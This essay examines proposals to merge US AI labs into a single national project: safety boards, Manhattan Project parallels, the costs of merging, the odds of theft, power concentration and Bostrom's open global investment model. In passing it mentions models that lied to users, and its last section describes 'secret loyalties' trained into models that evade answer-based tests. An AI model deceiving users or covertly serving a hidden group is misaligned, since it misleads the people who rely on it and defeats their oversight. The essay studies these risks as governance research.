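The board would also vote at planned checkpoints: before a large training run, after its first stage, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model received access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step's risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would need to make the board's decisions binding, because the government's Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only issue recommendations.

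Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on how much AI can speed up research, low enough for people to keep up with checking it. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it.

Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI far beyond today's models. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers make further breakthroughs. That delay would clash with the Commission's idea of a programme dedicated to racing. The project could set one pause threshold without worrying about a careless domestic rival, but its leaders might still overrule the board if they thought China was close behind.

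Most of these features could also work in separate labs. The White House Accord already calls for some of them, though it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a training run. Someone who likes the seven features could therefore ask Congress to require them at every lab without supporting a merger.

### What the Manhattan Project centralised

American officials often compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original project was less centralised than its name suggests.

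From 1942 the US Army, under General Leslie Groves, controlled the Manhattan Project's money, secrecy and access to scarce materials. Private companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The government was able to give the project one direction without merging these organisations.

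The project also tried several approaches at once. It built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and in 1945 passed uranium through all three in turn. It also made plutonium as a second bomb material. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its simple gun-type design wouldn't work with plutonium, so it switched to implosion, a harder method that a small group had already been studying. A single project can therefore keep the advantage of trying different ideas, but only if its leaders will fund approaches that may prove unnecessary.

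Unlike atomic energy in 1942, AI already has customers and private capital. The government was then the only possible buyer of a bomb, and it created most of the industry it came to control. A national AI project would instead have to take over companies that already have owners, competitors and users.

Money was also a stronger reason for state control then than it is now, because AI does not lack private investment. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment planned for Stargate, a private data-centre project led by OpenAI. Niall Ferguson's upper estimate of AI capital spending, $9 trillion over five years, averages 18 times as much a year. A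 government might still have other good reasons to take control of AI.

The atomic bomb project also had a clear end point, a bomb that exploded, and the main obstacle was producing enough uranium or plutonium. AI improves gradually, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so officials might find it much harder to decide when an AI project had done its job and should return the labs to their owners.

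*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that electricity is a better comparison for AI than the Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies developed and spread most of these technologies while governments bought what they needed. The paper also argues that nationalising the labs would be expensive and that a state can keep its technological superiority without doing so.

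This argument works well if AI's military value comes from products that people build with it, such as drones or software for planning attacks. The government can control those products and leave the general model in private hands. The argument works less well if the model itself can design weapons or disable a country's electricity grid, since anyone who runs the model has the weapon. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He considers the role his plan gives private companies unusually large by that standard.

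The Manhattan Project also shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can encourage risk-taking. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several of its scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. They had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. She therefore wants to separate the office that tracks China from the people who build the AI, because the builders might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster.

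### Whether state control would slow the work

Many people who support government involvement don't want the government to run an AI lab. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed, including some officials, thought it would run one badly. AI changes quickly, and developers have to make large, risky investments in people and equipment without waiting for a committee's approval. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to act late and clumsily at first. Before the Manhattan Project began in earnest, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. His colleague Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

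Supporters reply that the government can set the goals and leave daily work to the companies. Harris and Harris would limit the Department of Energy to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command. Aschenbrenner adds that governments can move fast in an emergency. In March 2020, weeks after American politicians had dismissed the danger of Covid-19, much of the country shut down and Congress approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of economic output.

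But approving money quickly is easier than combining three organisations. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much inefficiency would make a merger counterproductive. With the chips of three equal labs, a merged project would advance about 1.73 times as fast as one of them alone, so it would be slower than a single isolated lab only if bureaucracy cut its speed by more than 42 per cent. But separate labs also learn from each other. If shared ideas let them advance at 1.5 times the speed of an isolated lab, as in the earlier illustration, a loss of more than 13 per cent would make the merged project slower than the separate labs.

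Moving people and equipment would also take time. Suppose that research stops for $m$ months while the labs merge, and then continues at speed $v$. Separate labs would have kept working at speed $w$. The merged project catches up with where they would have been after

$$t = \frac{vm}{v-w}$$

months. With a six-month interruption and $v = 1.73$, this takes about 14 months if separate labs learn nothing from one another ($w = 1$), and about 45 months if they advance at 1.5. The interruption would also use up half of the 12 months that the AI Futures Project thinks a foreign follower would need to catch a halted leader.

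A government could avoid a complete stop by merging the labs in stages, or by leaving existing teams in place until the new site was ready. It would then have to run the old and new facilities at the same time, and the labs might keep racing during the transition.

Supporters who want a merger mainly for safety might welcome a few months' delay, provided the project continued its safety research and kept its lead. For those who want a merger in order to beat China, the same delay is a serious drawback.

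Choosing when to start involves a similar trade-off. Aschenbrenner would rather begin a couple of years before AI can rapidly improve itself, so that the project has time to secure its sites and learn to work as one organisation. Harris and Harris warn that important parts for data centres take years to obtain and that engineers may be unable to make existing buildings secure enough. But starting early would commit the government to an expensive merger before it knew whether the danger justified one.

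## Theft and concentrated power under a single project

A national project would bring a country's strongest AI models, and most of the people who understand them, into one organisation. Spies might find it harder to break into than three private labs, but its leaders would have more power than the head of any one lab has today. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed both points, along with racing, in a Forethought note first published in December 2024.

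### Forethought's tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson expect a single Western project to reduce racing among American developers, though perhaps not by much, and they can't tell whether it would ease or worsen the race with China. They think the project's models would be harder to steal, but that China would put more effort into stealing them. They also expect the project to concentrate power, by a little or a lot depending on its design.

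They conclude that it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it's probably net bad because it would concentrate power. They list several ways this could be wrong, including that only a single project might be able to keep its models safe from theft, and that governments might never regulate separate labs well enough to slow them down.

Whether centralising is worthwhile also depends on how likely AI itself is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers didn't intend) below 10 per cent. Suppose that centralising cut this risk by a fifth and raised the risk of dictatorship by 5 percentage points. Someone who feared both outcomes equally would reject centralising if the risk of catastrophe started at 10 per cent, because that risk would fall by only 2 points. The same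 person would accept it if the risk started at 75 per cent, as in Gan's calibration, because the risk would fall by 15 points. Hadshar told a reader that even if the risk were that high, a single project might backfire by intensifying the race with China.

Another reader of Forethought's note compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains some misaligned AIs. If every project has an independent 5 per cent chance of drawing one, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent with three projects and 23 per cent with five. Hadshar answered that more projects also means more attempts to make AI safe, and that she worried more about a lone misaligned AI than about one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. Davidson added that a single responsible lab could help all the others by sharing a solution. The reader doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable secrets.

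They disagree mainly about whether the world could recover if one project went wrong. Davidson thought it could for the next few years, but that this might change once AI was superhuman. In 2025, after several companies had released models that lied to users, he was more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he thought two were better than six. In the race models, the second developer adds more risk than any later one, so preferring two projects to one makes sense only if the second provides a very valuable domestic check on the first's power.

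### Guarding one project or several

The simplest theft would be to copy a model's weights, which a thief with enough chips could then run. A single project has only one set of systems to defend and one collection of software to check. The state could also give it protection that companies can't buy, such as counterintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that protecting weights from well-resourced states may be impossible without government help.

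Separate labs also differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can target the least secure one. One reader of Forethought's note supposed that a Chinese attack on a single project had a 50 per cent chance of success. If China divided its effort among three labs, its chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, but it would still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. The table extends this calculation.

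| Chance of theft from each lab | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 33% | 55% | 70% | 86% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |

For three labs to have the same overall chance of a theft as the single project, each would have to be more than twice as hard to steal from. But the table assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. If all the labs used the same flawed software, a thief who could break into one could probably break into them all. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than in the table, but a successful thief would steal more.

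Hadshar replied that separate labs don't have to be as secure as a single project, as long as they are secure enough for the danger their models pose. She expected the US government to be able to bring two to five projects up to level 4, and maybe level 5, of RAND's security scale. Level 5 is the highest and would stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If this cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent per lab, the chance of at least one theft across three labs would be 27 per cent. This is well below the reader's 50 per cent for a single project, but a single project with the same protection would face only a 10 per cent chance.

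A very large project might lose some of its advantage because it would have more people and buildings to watch. Hadshar gave the example of a government that wants to beat China and replaces three labs of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. If one employee in a thousand were willing to steal a model, the chance of employing at least one such person would be 26 per cent with 300 employees and 63 per cent with 1,000. The project could avoid much of this added risk by limiting access to the weights. If only 100 of the 1,000 employees had access, the chance that at least one of them would be willing to steal the model would be about 10 per cent.

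Harris and Harris consider insiders a serious problem at today's labs. They write that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to mainland China, including some US citizens, as sources. A merger wouldn't remove a spy who already worked at one of the labs, and it might let that person see the other labs' work unless it came with new background checks and strict limits on access.

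A single project might also attract attacks earlier. A reader objected that early theft does little harm, because early models are weak. Hadshar answered that earlier attacks would leave the project less time to build its defences, and she wasn't confident the defences would be ready before the models became dangerous.

Forethought expects centralisation to do more to keep models from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest reason to steal them. Reducing the number of groups with dangerous models would help even if China still stole them.

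### Comparing at equal capability

One reader criticised Forethought for comparing the two arrangements on the same date, and proposed comparing them at equal model capability instead, because most of the danger depends on what a model can do. On any given date, a single project with pooled chips might have a stronger model than separate labs would, so China would want it more. At equal capability, the model is equally worth stealing whoever built it, and the single project guards it better. The effect of reaching that capability sooner is then a separate question.

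Suppose separate labs would build a dangerous model in 30 months and strong defences take 24 months. A merged project working 1.73 times as fast, as in Gan's equations, could build the model in about 17 months, but would then have to guard it for seven months with unfinished defences. It could also wait until month 24 and still finish six months before the labs would have. The danger therefore comes from building the model before the defences are ready, and a project hurrying to beat China might well do that.

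Hadshar accepted that her thinking was probably somewhat confused, but she and Davidson still expected China to try harder to steal a national project's model than an equally capable one from a private lab. They thought China would infer from a decision to centralise that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. The reader found this plausible but didn't think it gave China a stronger "incentive", since the model would be no more useful. The authors changed the word to "motivation".

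The argument that a single project would attract more serious attacks depends mostly on how China interprets the labs' merger. It's weaker for a project set up to make AI safe than for one announced as an attempt to win a race, and weaker still if Chinese spies are already doing all they can to get into the separate labs.

### What a theft does to the lead

If a country has only one project, a single theft can erase its whole lead. Suppose three American labs are six, five and three months ahead of China. A thief who copies the third lab's model reduces the American lead from six months to three. If the labs had merged and were nine months ahead, one theft would erase the whole lead, except for the time China needed to get the model running. In reality, the leading American labs are close together, so stealing from any of them would close most of the gap.

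The merged project may still keep a larger lead on average. Suppose a theft erases the whole lead. If the merged project has a nine-month lead and a 50 per cent chance of theft, it keeps an average of 4.5 months. If three equally advanced labs have a six-month lead and a 70 per cent chance of at least one theft, they keep an average of 1.8 months.

That average doesn't show what happens when nobody notices the theft. A project that believes it is nine months ahead might stop for six months to work on safety. If China already has a copy of the project's best model, China could take the lead during the pause. A larger lead is only useful for safety if the project can be fairly sure the lead still exists, so detecting a theft matters almost as much as preventing one.

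If China stole the project's model, it would not necessarily keep pace, because the project would still have its own copy, chips and methods and could keep improving the model. China would have to build on the stolen copy with its own chips, although the copy might speed up its research. But a single project could lose more than weights, because it would also hold the research notes and code of every lab merged into it. Someone who got deep into its systems might learn how to build the next model as well as how to run the current one.

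### How a single project removes checks

A single project has no domestic rival to expose its misconduct or compete for its customers. One reader pointed out that it would still want to make money by selling access. Forethought replied that the project could sell a weaker model at a monopoly price and keep the best one for itself. Everyone outside the project would then have worse tools for checking its claims or competing with it.

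Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. The steel companies could challenge President Truman's seizure because they owned the mills and could pay for lawyers. If the government already owned the only AI project, there would be no private owner to sue. Other people might struggle to prove that the project had harmed them, since officials could classify the evidence. Even if they won, judges would depend on the government to obey their orders.

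Employees are another check, because they can refuse instructions, resign or tell the public. Under a single project, an engineer who resigned would have no other frontier lab in the country to join, and revealing classified work can be a crime. A leader who wants to seize power illegally also needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, but would need far fewer of them if AI could do their jobs.

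The state's own power makes the loss of these checks more serious. Forethought expects the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are, but notes that there is only one president, with limited time. A single project gets all the time the president can give to AI developers. The project gains access to the government's money and authority, the government gains the strongest AI, and the two become less independent of each other.

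Hadshar and Davidson mention two effects that favor a single project. Fierce competition gives chief executives an excuse to move fast and skip internal checks. A single project could also reduce the global concentration of power if it slowed the United States enough for China to keep pace, though they give this little weight.

Having several labs is also less useful if one pulls far ahead. The first lab to automate its research might improve so quickly that its rivals could no longer keep it in check. Forethought considers this a serious risk but thinks regulation could prevent it.

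### The case for public control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the case for government leadership if AI improves so fast that the first AGI project could dominate the world. A company's AI would by default obey its board or its chief executive, whom the public doesn't elect. A chief executive with superhuman AI might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board stayed in control, the largest shareholders would have enormous political power. Company law isn't meant to govern that kind of power, and democracy is the best system anyone has tried for doing so.

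Forethought also expects that a government would step in if a private company came close to such power, so a public project planned in advance might be better than one set up in a hurry. But the government's ability to watch a company, and take it over by force if necessary, is itself a check on that company. No domestic institution could do the same to a project that the government already ran.

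Foreign governments might restrain a state project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. Forethought would prefer several democracies to run the project together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But a joint project would have fewer outside opponents able to restrain it, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* notes that more participants could make the project harder to secure.

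An elected government doesn't guarantee democratic control, especially over a secret project. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman didn't know about it while he was vice president. The case for public control is therefore much stronger if Congress can inspect the project and cut off its funding than if it only approves a secret budget.

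### Open global investment

Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, instead proposes an open global investment (OGI) model, in which private companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell.

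In the several-company form, OGI-N, the labs keep competing much as they do now. Bostrom describes the whole model as "basically the status quo", or a more complete version of it. In the one-company form, OGI-1, the government helps a single "AGI Corp" get far ahead. It could subsidise the company, restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors without antitrust action. Any one foreign country might own up to, say, 20 per cent of the company.

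Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. If AGI is much like other technologies, he thinks competition will bring faster progress and lower prices. If a leading developer needs to pause to make its AI safe, he sees a reason to have only one developer. Under OGI-N, the version with several companies, each company is also less able to keep a harmful product off the market, because a competitor can sell it instead.

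He offers three main replies to people who want nationalisation. An American state project would give no ownership to the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere. Foreign investors, including members of China's elite, would have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned. Finally, the company and the government would split power, and each could block the other.

Bostrom also compares inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans had equal control of a state project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares. His model is therefore more equal by this measure, though both distributions are extremely unequal.

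The comparison covers share ownership, but votes could be much more concentrated. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests that ordinary shares might carry one vote each and a special class 1,000. If 0.1 per cent of shares were special and the rest ordinary, holders of the special shares could together outvote everyone else. He would prefer votes to be spread widely, but he also suggests giving some of the special shares to the founders.

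The most serious criticism of OGI is that a government can't credibly promise to leave such a company alone. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, reports Bostrom's reply that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable. Bostrom also argues that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the government to keep its financial promises. But a government gains far less by defaulting on its bonds than by seizing the most powerful technology in the world. The temptation to seize it would also grow as the company succeeded, just when investors would most need the promise.

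Bostrom partly accepts this. He thinks AGI companies may be easier to nationalise than weapons makers, because they would earn huge profits while employing few people and perhaps putting many others out of work. His remedies include treaties, data centres abroad and remote switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval. Stopping the company would then take at least six countries acting together. The US government would have to agree to this arrangement in advance, and nobody could be sure that it wouldn't later find a way around the switches.

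OGI-1, the single-company model, has a bigger credibility problem than OGI-N, which allows several companies. OGI-1 needs a government strong enough to suppress every rival but restrained enough to respect the company it has created. Under OGI-N, a government would have to seize several companies to gain the same control, and their investors would have a shared interest in resisting. But OGI-N does nothing by itself to stop the companies from racing.

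Wei Dai objects that OGI rewards lab leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that it might be wrong to punish people financially for responding to incentives that already existed, though he would accept higher taxes.

### Safeguards with one developer and with several

A single project would have less power if it only trained the basic models and tested them for catastrophic risks, leaving the rest to private companies, as Forethought suggests. A commenter who developed the idea wanted more than five such companies, and a ban on the project using its AI for lobbying or to influence public opinion. This arrangement would end the domestic race to train bigger models and still give customers a choice. But the project would have each new model before anyone else, so it would have to obey the ban just when it had the most to gain by breaking it. With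 several developers, a similar division of power is possible if a separate public body has to approve the training of much stronger models.

Outside auditors could work with one developer or several, but they would be more independent with several. A regulator could hire experts from one lab to check another, and could refuse a licence to a lab that kept auditors out. Auditors of a single state project would depend on the government that ran it, and most of the people who understood its models would work there. Congress would need its own technical staff with a legal right to see the models. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests extending US whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

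Competition already encourages several developers to give the public wide access to their models. With a single project, a law would have to require that access, and a later government could repeal it. Forethought thinks such rules could be useful even with several developers, if one gets too far ahead. The leader might have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (which also counts improvements in algorithms) of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, competitors could get models about a year behind the leader's, and if it grew tenfold in a month, about a month behind. The rule would therefore allow a shorter lead as progress sped up. It would also put copies of strong models in more places, giving thieves more opportunities to steal them.

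Secret loyalties are a danger under either arrangement. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person or group, for example by slanting its advice or helping them take power. According to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, it is already possible to train simple secret loyalties into open models so that tests of the models' answers don't reveal them. A ban would therefore be hard to enforce by testing alone, and inspectors would also need to see how a developer trained its model and who could change the training. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open problems whether looking inside a model can expose a secret loyalty and whether anyone can then remove it.

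Such inspections could work with any number of developers, but a hidden loyalty in a single project's model would do more damage, because the whole government might rely on that model. With several developers, officials could ask models from different labs about an important decision and investigate any differences in their answers. That would help unless the same people had tampered with all the models.
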